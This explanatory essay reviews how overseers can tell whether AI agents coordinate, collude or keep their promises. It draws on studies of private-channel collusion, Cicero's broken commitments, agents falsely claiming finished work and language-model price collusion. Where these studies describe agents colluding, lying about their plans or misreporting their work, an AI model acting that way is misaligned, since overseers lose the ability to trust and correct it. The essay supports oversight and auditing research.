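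#### Effects that cancel out

Some systems let agents pass activations directly instead of text. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested one of them on school mathematics with a small Qwen model. Adding the channel changed accuracy by −1.0 percentage point, which looks like a channel that does nothing. The researchers then gave the receiver messages that the sender had produced for other problems. Those lowered accuracy by 6.2 points compared with no message, and the right message was 5.2 points better than the wrong ones:

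−6.17 + 5.17 = −1.00

So the receiver did use the content, but receiving any message at all hurt its performance slightly more than the content helped. The sender may also have been unnecessary, since a message that the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation did at least as well, within the margin of error. With a larger Qwen model, both effects changed sign. On harder mathematics problems, that larger model scored 10 points higher with a message from a separate sender than with its own, although this estimate comes from only 40 problems.

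A wrong message can also do more harm than no message. When *LatBridge* (2026) replaced messages with ones from other problems of the same type, the accuracy of the receiving Qwen models fell from 22.7% to 0.4% on a mathematics test. This drop is strong evidence that the receivers used the messages, but poor evidence of how much the right message helps, because the receivers might have scored above 0.4% with no message.

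If substituting other messages never changes what the receiver does, the receiver may still be willing to listen. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a machine requires and another knows which one was delivered. All combinations are equally likely, so each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the connectors match. If they exchange only these estimates, neither learns anything, though both are honest and attentive. If they named the connectors instead, they would know whether the two match. Finding no effect also doesn't rule out coordination, because copies of one model can make matching choices without messages.

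### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually for two or more rounds. A vote then normally decides the group's answer. Developers adopted the method because the group tends to beat a single agent. But the group might win only because it has more votes. Researchers can test this by skipping the discussion and taking a vote on the first answers.

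*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting without debate, using five agents on seven sets of questions. With a Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72% correct, the best form of debate 74%, and a vote without debate 77%. With a Llama model, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The gap was much larger on arithmetic. Qwen agents got 99% by voting on their first answers, 76% after two rounds of debate in which every agent saw all the answers, and 67% after three.

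Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which debate leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. An agent's belief works like an urn. Suppose it holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that the agent answers correctly with probability 3/5. It hears from one peer, who is also right with probability 3/5, and adds a ball for whatever the peer said. Its chance of being right rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4. On average it is

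0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

exactly where it began. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, too, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

In this model, every answer an agent hears changes its belief, but the changes cancel out on average. So if voting beats debate, that doesn't show that the debaters ignored each other. The arithmetic results suggest that they did influence each other. Five independent answers can outvote an occasional mistake, but once agents have copied from one another, they make the same mistakes, and the vote corrects fewer of them.

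The crucial assumption is that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. If good arguments were more convincing than bad ones, beliefs would drift towards the truth and debate would help. The same study found some signs of this on questions from professional medicine, where every form of debate with the Qwen model beat voting by one or two points. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate reached 84.2% on these questions, against 82.4% for voting. On school mathematics, voting still beat debate when the agents played different roles, by 93.7% to 89.0%.

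The researchers also changed the rules of debate to favour correct answers. In one version, an agent that had answered correctly kept that answer permanently, and after five rounds the average rose to 83%, well above voting. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. A usable version, in which an agent keeps its answer if it agrees with the majority, raised two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% the agents got by voting without discussion.

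All the debaters saw the same question, so their messages could add arguments but few new facts. This is probably the main reason messages helped so much less here than in Zhu's tasks, where the receiver could not finish safely without them. Filtering the messages may also help. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a form of debate that passes on only a varied selection of the agents' messages. This method scored higher than majority voting in eight of twelve comparisons, by up to 6.5 points, and lower in the other four, by up to 7.4.

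## Do agents carry out the plans they agree on?

An overseer who cannot rerun agents with altered messages can still compare what the agents agreed to do with what they did. If agent A promised to check the odd-numbered invoices, the file log shows whether A opened them. Nakamura and colleagues based Colosseum, their audit of collusion, on this kind of comparison. They found that what agents said often differed from what they did, although their significance tests weaken the finding about actions.

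### Two agents with a private channel

Colosseum has three kinds of task, and in each one a team of agents talks before it acts. In the hospital task, agents that represent departments schedule patients for treatment, while another agent moves scarce supplies around. In the meeting task, each agent picks time slots for a person whose calendar is partly private. In the software task, each agent represents an engineer and takes at most one ticket (a small job such as writing a test).

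The software team earns points for finished tickets, with more for urgent ones. It loses points for effort and whenever two agents take the same ticket. The effort penalty depends on an agent's skills. In one run, the penalty for a two-hour ticket was 2.24 points for an agent called Gillian, whose skills fitted the work, and 3.50 for another called Stefania. Each agent can see only its own effort penalties, so the agents have good reason to talk.

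The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a second channel that only those two could read. In the unprompted condition, the instructions presented the private channel just like the public one and didn't hint at collusion. In the prompted condition, the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward. A control group worked on the same problems without a private channel.

To measure talk, a judge model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure action, the researchers used regret, the reward an agent lost against its best available choice:

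regret = best reward the agent could have had, with all other choices unchanged − reward it received

Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the private channel minus the average regret of the two inside it. Suppose A and B share the channel and C and D do not:

| Agent | Best available reward | Reward received | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 1 |
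| C | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 2 |

A and B average 0.5 and C and D average 3, so the coalition advantage is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. That alone proves little, because A and B may have had an easier choice. The audit therefore reports how much the advantage changes when the agents have a private channel. If the same four agents have an advantage of 0.5 on the same tickets without the channel, the change is +2.

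### Results for 19 models

| | Coalition advantage rose | Judge's score rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 57.89% (11 models) | 10.53% (2 models) |
| Private channel and instruction to collude | 78.95% (15 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from these counts that a private channel on its own leads mostly to hidden collusion, in which agents act jointly without incriminating talk. But one column counts any rise in advantage, while the other counts only rises of at least a full point in the judge's score. If the channel did nothing and each model's advantage were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a rise about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would show one only about 1% of the time, so luck is a much poorer explanation of the result with the instruction.

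The averages in the paper's appendix suggest the opposite of the counts, and they deserve more weight because they account for how large each change was. Across all 19 models, the private channel alone raised the judge's score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval, −0.52 to 1.19, includes zero. The channel therefore reliably changed what the agents said, but these data don't show whether it changed what they did. This is nearly the reverse of hidden collusion, and the appendix describes the behaviour as mainly attempted collusion.

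Even the rise in suspicious talk may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. On the judge's scale, 1 means very weak hints and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one unprompted private message, an agent claims a job, suggests that its partner take another and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" Three people rated 36 of the transcripts. Their rankings were somewhat similar to the judge's, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as a single person did. So the judge rates transcripts roughly as people do, but people may also mistake teamwork for collusion.

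Models whose talk became more suspicious did not gain more advantage. The correlation between the two changes was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and with only 19 models, the first could plausibly lie between −0.63 and +0.24. The correlation also uses only each model's averages, so it can't show whether a given model's most conspiratorial conversations came before its most self-serving choices.

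In a follow-up with one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the private channel did raise coalition advantage significantly, by 2.18 points across 50 versions of the problem. But the researchers picked this model because it had already shown a large rise, and they rightly call the result exploratory.

Two features of the design limit what an overseer can learn from it. First, Colosseum assumes that the auditor knows who is in the coalition. An overseer who doesn't know would have to check 15 possible pairs among six agents, and some pair will usually seem to have an advantage by chance. Second, the private channel gives two agents extra communication as well as secrecy, and the extra messages could help them choose well for innocent reasons. A control group in which two agents get an additional channel that everyone can read would help separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

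### Collusion on paper

In the clearest case of "collusion on paper" in Colosseum, six Kimi-K2-Instruct agents worked on software tickets, and two of them had instructions to collude. Those two talked as if they were colluding but gained little.

One possible reason was that other agents had taken the good tickets first, so the researchers let the colluders choose before everyone else. This made no significant difference. The colluders passed over better tickets that were available on their turns. The researchers blame the agents' inability to coordinate, but the result fits equally well with the agents never using the plan to make their choices, in which case they were only performing coordination.

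Regret measures how well a plan worked, so it can't show whether the agents followed it. Two colluders could follow a foolish plan exactly and score badly. Something like this happened when the researchers told colluders to win over other agents by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, the coalition's regret rose to more than two and a half times its usual level because the colluders converged on the same attractive ticket. To measure follow-through, an auditor has to identify the specific action each agent promised and check the log for it.

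### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy suits this method well because players, who each control a European power, negotiate freely and then submit written orders for their armies and fleets. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied 24 games between people and Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the game in ordinary English. They recorded the moves each player intended before talking, extracted the moves mentioned in the messages, and compared both with the final orders.

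They count a commitment as broken if a player announces a move and then leaves it out of its final orders. They count a player as persuaded if its final orders include a move that another player suggested and that it had not originally planned. For example, if Germany agrees with England to enter Sweden but attacks Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany planned to sail into the North Sea but goes to Sweden because England proposed it, England has persuaded Germany.

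People broke commitments to other people in 1.5% of their messages and to Cicero in 1.2%. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people. Most messages contain no promise, so these figures don't show what share of promises were kept. Only 51% of the broken commitments the detector flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. Its errors may therefore explain part of the modest gap between Cicero and people.

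By contrast, *AI Deception* (2023) argues that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception and systematically betrayed its allies when the alliances no longer served its goal of winning. Both accounts can be right, because the detector checks for specific moves and misses broken alliances, and a single betrayal can decide a game while hardly affecting a rate per message.

### Planned lies and changed minds

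A broken promise looks the same in a log whether the agent planned to break it or changed its mind later. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to distinguish the two cases by having agents write a private plan before each public announcement. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, and every agent saw all the announcements before acting. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement and the agent then followed the plan.

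How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, but it broke its word 61.9% of the time in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all suffer a loss. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. So how often a model keeps its word in one task is a poor guide to how often it will in another.

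In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the broken promises were premeditated. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's were. An agent that has offered to volunteer has an obvious reason to withdraw when another agent also offers. It then breaks its promise because of the other agent's message, so broken promises in this game may be a sign that messages matter. The private plan is itself text that a model produced, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and may not show what drove the choice.

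Their restaurant game shows that a count of broken promises is a poor measure of cooperation. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of pleasure and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3 points, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. But a diner who alone switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more points of pleasure and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, for a net gain of 3.8 points.

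GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time, ordering the expensive dish and earning 2 points each. Llama agents broke theirs 98.4% of the time, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 points each. Scoring only follow-through would make the two groups look equally unreliable, even though the Llama agents reached almost the best joint result. That result doesn't show that they coordinated, since five copies of one model may each have settled on the cheap dish independently.

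*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier experiment, found a higher rate of promise-breaking in general. Nine models broke their public promises in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. But the experimenters had written the promises and told each model that it had made them. The result therefore shows how weakly a stated commitment binds a model told to maximise its payoff, but it doesn't estimate how often agents abandon plans they made themselves.

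### Reports of work that nobody did

Agents' own reports of what they did are a poor substitute for a log. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each added a feature to the same software, working in separate copies and exchanging messages. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. When the researchers merged the two copies, the check was missing. The other agent had relied on the report and could not see the first agent's copy.

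The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 32% to agents not doing what they had promised. In another 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. The strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

Newer studies of agents that work alone still find false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks much like the invoice job, in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. If A and B both report finishing their halves of the folder, the overseer still has to check which files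 they opened.

The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents. He told Scientific American, in *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, that agents would phone him to describe work they claimed to have done that day but hadn't. He guessed that about 10% of what they told him was made up.

Some false reports describe a change the agent really made but misstate what it achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new limit. Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 69.3% overstated the success of the work.

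### Why agents may fail to act without pretending

An agent may promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is named for such promises, for example "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. When four small open models had no suitable tools and no information about their situation, 45.9% of their responses to requests for things like reminders contained an empty promise or a similar failure. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, the figure was 4.4%.

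Telling the small models when they would run and what they could remember cut these failures nearly in half, which suggests that many of the promises were made because the models lacked this information. But when the models had a scheduling tool, the same information made no difference, and they kept promising reminders without setting them. An auditor can tell these cases apart by checking whether the agent had a tool for the job and whether it called that tool.

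Others in the system can also keep agents from carrying out a plan. In Colosseum's hospital task, colluding departments that tried to favour themselves without harming the overall result did much worse than coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies. The departments' regret was 0.2 to 0.32, where 0 is the best possible outcome, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for coalitions with the supply agent. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the gap to the departments' limited choice of actions. An overseer who dismissed the departments' plans as play-acting might later give one of them control of the supplies, which could let them carry out those plans.

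Plans change for legitimate reasons too. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a German player who agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England. The agent that received a promise may also have cancelled it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models drop a promise when anyone directly releases them from it, while smaller ones keep it even after the agent or person they made it to has released them. An auditor should therefore read the messages that came after a promise before counting it as broken.

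### Why follow-through does not show that the talk mattered

Cicero writes its messages from moves it has already planned, so its messages and orders can match even if the conversation influences neither. To test whether talking helped, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent ordinary English, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the better of the other two conditions added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

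In *CooperBench*, pairs of coding agents that could exchange messages made fewer conflicting edits than pairs that couldn't, so talking did affect where they worked. But it did not significantly raise the share of tasks they completed. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that agreed on which lines each would edit and kept to the agreement, but failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

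Colosseum offers some evidence that private plans can matter when agents are told to collude. The researchers added a monitor that read the private channel and posted any coalition plans on the public one. Across 40 versions of the software task, coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the public notice was also a new message to everyone, and the other agents may simply have reacted to it. Replacing the private messages with neutral text, as in Zhu's experiments, would show more directly whether the two colluders needed them. It is similarly unclear whether the tasks that OpenAI's agents assigned one another on a message board in July 2026 affected what they did, even where an agent did the task labeled with its name.

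## Is matching behaviour coordinated or only alike?

Copies of one model given the same prompt tend to make the same choice, as the Llama diners may have done when they ordered the cheap dish. Before concluding that agents coordinated, an observer needs to know how often they would have matched if none could affect the others.

### How alike are two copies?

Suppose agents A and B cannot communicate, and each picks one of four folders to work on first. If every folder were equally likely, they would pick the same one 25% of the time. But suppose the model they share picks the top folder with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Two independent copies then match with probability

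0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52.

An observer who compared 52% with 25% would mistake a shared habit for coordination.

Shared inputs cause the same mistake. If the operator marks a different folder as urgent each day and both agents always start there, they match every day, even though each agent spreads its choices across all four folders over many days. A fairer baseline pairs A with a copy of B from a separate run with the same prompt and folders. This keeps everything the agents have in common, but A cannot have influenced that copy of B. If these pairs match as often as A and the real B do, the agents' similarity is enough to explain the matching.

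The problem matters in competition law because rival firms may buy the same pricing software. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for firms whose similar models or shared data make them behave more alike than their formal independence would suggest. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) models firms that use the same learning algorithm in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The firms' choices can look coordinated even though the models leave out the evidence courts often look for, such as efforts to communicate regularly. Accounts with one owner can likewise post at matching times because the owner set the schedule.

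When copies of an agent reliably do different but complementary things, their likeness is a much poorer explanation for their behaviour. A statistical method called information decomposition is based on this idea.

### Redundancy and synergy

If you toss two fair coins, seeing one leaves the chance that they match at 50%, but seeing both tells you whether they do. Whether they match is the target here, which computer scientists call the parity of the two bits. The coins together provide one bit of information about the target (enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers), and all of it is synergy, information that the sources provide only in combination.

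Now glue the coins together so that they always land the same way up, and let the target be whether they show heads. Either coin settles it, and looking at the second adds nothing. This bit is redundancy, information that each source provides separately. Information may also be unique to one source. The total that two sources carry about a target is therefore

total = redundancy + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy.

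The equation doesn't determine how much of the information is redundant, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy. A common definition uses the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources carry individually. This gives the right answers for the coins but can fail in other cases. For example, two agents might each repeat their own last move, high or low, and ignore each other. If the target is the pair of their next moves, each agent's last move carries one bit about the pair, and together they carry two. The definition counts one bit as redundant and the other as synergy, even though the agents' moves share no information. A positive synergy score is therefore weak evidence of coordination until researchers compare it with a suitable baseline.

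### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied information decomposition to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group.

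Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. Suppose the target is 105 and all ten agents use binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. They soon get stuck between guessing 10 each, for a total of 100, and 11 each, for a total of 110. They can reach 105 only if some guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended binary search. The second added a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the persona and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

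The prompts did not significantly change how often groups won, but they changed how the agents behaved. With personas, more groups contained agents that differed consistently from one another, for instance because one always guessed low, and the instruction to think about the others increased this further. The current guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But the three guesses together predicted it no better than the best two of them, so this was not a sign of complicated teamwork.

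Synergy was more strongly associated with success in groups that also had more redundancy (interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014, in a regression on the log-odds of winning), but neither predicted success by itself. Riedl suggests that a group needs both a common direction and different contributions. The regression uses only the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop structure. But nobody assigned groups their levels of synergy, so something else may have caused both synergy and success.

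#### Baselines without coordination

Riedl built several baselines to represent groups that don't coordinate. One swaps the guesses of different agents within each round, which preserves each round's sum but destroys any lasting roles. Another cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and shuffles their order. This breaks up both the longer patterns between agents and each agent's own habits, so two agents that only repeat themselves might still score above this baseline.

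The most useful baseline for agents built on one model is a simulated group whose members all follow binary search and nothing else. Riedl subtracted its behaviour from that of the real agents, to see whether any synergy remained beyond what independent agents would produce by reacting to the same feedback. In a check that sorted guesses into three levels, the choice of baseline reversed the result. The figures below are p-values for synergy above zero:

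| What Riedl removed first | Plain | Persona | Think about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight-line trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Simulated binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl trusts the lower row, which seems right because every prompt recommended binary search. But the evidence is fragile. It rests on one p-value of 0.025 among many tests. By another of Riedl's measures, fewer groups showed significant synergy when told to think about the others (18%) than with the plain prompt (37%).

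Results with other models were mixed too. The instruction raised the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash groups from 60% to 71%, but personas alone raised it to 75%. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B won 11% of their games with the plain prompt and 5.5% with the instruction. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles when 8 was too low and 9 too high, because they overlooked that the other agents' guesses had changed.

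#### Should every claim of emergence pass this test?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers call AI systems "emergent" or "more than the sum of their parts" too loosely. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. By this standard, a team that beats a single agent isn't necessarily emergent, because it may do better only by having more votes. Perfectly synchronised clones can't qualify, because they provide only redundant information.

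Some object that simpler statistics would be enough. Riedl and Rosas agree that these are useful, but say that they often mix synergy with redundancy, and that the decomposition at least makes clear which of the two a statistic captures. They concede that the result depends on what counts as a part, the target, the time scale, and the definition of redundancy. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets and may miss patterns that involve more agents.

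This is a reasonable criterion for emergence, but it would be a poor one for coordination. Two people who agree to meet at noon both arrive at noon, and their behaviour is redundant because the agreement worked. Two firms that charge the same high price also look redundant, whether they are colluding or have merely bought the same software. Economists can separate those cases by disturbing one firm and watching the other.

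### Forcing a price cut

Calvano et al. (2020) let two learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The algorithms exchanged no messages, but each could see the prices both had charged in the previous period. Each used Q-learning to estimate, by trial and error, the long-run profit from charging each possible price after each pair of previous prices. The algorithms usually settled on prices well above the competitive level.

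Economists don't count high prices alone as collusion. In a cartel, each firm keeps its price high because its rivals would punish a cut. So once prices had settled, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their learned rules again. The rival typically cut its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the punishment made the initial cut unprofitable.

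Two controls supported the view that the algorithms were colluding. Algorithms with no memory can't punish, and the threat of later punishment can't deter algorithms that optimise only for the current period. Both kinds ended up fairly close to competitive prices. After a small forced price cut, the two competing algorithms also went below the cut price, which would be odd if they were only returning to their long-run prices.

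### Genuine or spurious?

Other researchers found high prices in markets where punishment was impossible. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguished genuine collusion, which relies on reward and punishment, from spurious collusion, in which algorithms charge high prices because they have not learned that cutting them would raise profits.

In the note, the same algorithm produced both genuine and spurious collusion, depending on how it explored. In a market where each unit cost 1 and a monopolist would charge 2, algorithms without memory that tried prices at random learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest price above cost that they could choose. Other algorithms began with inflated estimates of what every price would earn and moved on from a price only when it earned less than estimated. These settled on much higher prices, although they had no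 memory and so could not punish a price cut. The forced price cut distinguished the two kinds of collusion, because algorithms that had explored at random and could remember past prices punished it, while the spuriously colluding ones did not. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) also lists too little exploration among the conditions for spurious collusion.

But a rival's price cut after a deviation may not be a punishment for it. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that the algorithms also start a price war after a forced price increase, even though such an increase hardly threatens a cartel. Calvano and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this work in the 2023 note. They replied that some textbook strategies punish any departure from the agreed price, but called it puzzling that algorithms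 learn to do so by trial and error. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that algorithms can also learn to punish themselves after a deviation, without taking account of what the rival did.

In the most thorough challenge, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, stopped the learning and repeated the forced price cut. Prices followed the familiar pattern, returning to their old level or cycle in 98% of pairs. But in 914 of the pairs, prices reached the same level or cycle from every possible starting point, so their return is weak evidence of punishment because they would have returned after any disturbance.

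They also calculated the best sequence of prices a firm could choose if its partner's pricing rule stayed fixed. The single-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as expected from the original experiment, but the best sequence raised profits by 17.5% on average. This evidence suggests that prices stay high because neither algorithm tries the deviations that would increase its profits.

This seems to conflict with Calvano et al., who calculated that in about half of their sessions both algorithms were already responding optimally to each other along the path they followed. Differences in training might explain part of the disagreement. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for a fixed number of steps with regular restarts, and their check under rules closer to those of the original study covered only five pairs. Their result also doesn't rule out genuine collusion by other algorithms.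 *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, more advanced algorithms reach collusive prices much faster than Q-learning does, and that neither side could do better by deviating from those prices.

In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from separate training runs, so that each faced a partner it had not trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. All the algorithms had the same design and the same kind of training, so if likeness explained the high prices, the new pairs should have kept prices high too. The original partners had adapted to each other, and in that limited sense they had coordinated, even if neither was enforcing a cartel.

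### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market. They instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the competitor was an AI. The agents could not exchange messages, but each wrote plans for its own later use. Across 42 runs of 300 periods, the agents generally charged more than the competitive price. They charged more when their prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

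The researchers tested whether the written plans mattered by returning to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a price higher by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the plans influenced the agents that wrote them, although the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for some of the change.

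Their evidence for punishment is weaker. When the rival's price had been lower by 1 in the previous period, an agent with the profit-focused prompt lowered its own by about 0.10, and an agent with the other prompt by 0.02. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with reward and punishment, but a firm that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a firm would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut in this market. The two sets of figures come from different methods, but the GPT-4 agents seem to have reacted less than an ordinary competitor would.

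Tran and Yu instead forced the deviation by copying a running market and cutting one agent's price by 10% in the copy. They used the same random draws in both versions, so any later difference came almost entirely from the cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that maximises current profit would drop to between 1.73 and 1.76, whereas a rival that matches the cut in full would drop to 1.63.

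Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, matching it in full. But only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices, and it was unclear whether the cut made or lost money. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

Many of the others charged high prices out of habit, regardless of the market. Multiplying every price and cost by ten, as if switching to a smaller currency unit, should leave a firm's strategy unchanged, but it moved Qwen3-8B from well above the monopoly price to just below it. In a trading game, two copies of a small Qwen model that had trained against copies of itself earned about as much as a cartel would, so an observer who saw only their profits could easily have called them one. But each ordered a quantity equal to the asset value printed in its prompt. Neither reacted when the other deviated, and a single copy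 traded the same way with no rival.

Further training produced pairs of agents that earned the same profits for different reasons. Tran and Yu trained some agents against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting it. When they paired agents of each kind with their own copies, both pairs' profits were about 96% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the runs they highlight, agents trained against the copying rival didn't respond when their partner was forced to cut its price, so cheating would have been profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced agents that made cheating unprofitable.

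Comparing identical and mixed pairs of models doesn't settle whether matching behaviour comes from coordination or only from likeness. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical, patient agents keep prices high and that differences between them generally weaken this effect. But a pair of models of different sizes still kept prices high, with one leading and the other following. Agents that differ may find it harder to coordinate and are also less likely to act alike, so either could explain the lower prices in mixed pairs.

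### What can be learned from silent agents?

When agents exchange no messages, the methods answer different questions:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pair agents from separate runs, and find that they match less often | The matching depends on the particular partner | How the partners keep it up |
| Find synergy beyond a baseline of independent agents | The agents' behaviour is informative in combination | Whether one agent's action caused another's |
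| Force one agent to deviate, and see the other respond | One agent's action affects the other's | Whether the response serves a shared aim |
| Calculate the best possible deviation, and find that none pays | Neither agent gains by abandoning the pattern alone | Whether the agents aimed for this result |

Information decomposition can use ordinary logs, so it suits an overseer who cannot interfere with the agents. But it needs many rounds and a baseline that contains everything the agents share. Forcing one agent to deviate gives direct evidence of influence, but it requires control over that agent and works only if the other agent can observe what happened.

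Suppose agents A and B split a folder of invoices, with A checking the odd-numbered ones and B the even, without discussing it during the task. The overseer can make A check invoice 2 and see whether B, which can read the file log, now skips it. If B repeatedly skips it after this intervention, but not in otherwise identical runs without it, B is adjusting to A. If B still checks it, the split may have come from the operator's instructions or from an earlier agreement that B follows rigidly, so this result doesn't rule out coordination.

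None of these tests can detect an intention that left no trace in behaviour. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes a hypothetical seller who flips a coin to choose between a collusive pricing algorithm and an innocent one. If the coin picks the innocent algorithm, an auditor with only the market data sees the same prices an honest seller would have set.

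## Did the agents on Moltbook coordinate?

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents seldom answered one another, and the clearest coordination on the site came from four accounts that somebody probably ran with a script. Within days of the opening, agents seemed to have founded a religion, proposed a private language, called for the end of humanity and planned a strike, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". People could have written any of these posts themselves or told their agents to write them.

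### How the agents woke and posted

Most of the agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a text file and can add abilities by installing "skills" (instruction files). According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the Moltbook skill added a recurring job to the agent's schedule, known as its heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it. It read the feed, perhaps commented or posted, and then stopped until the next heartbeat.

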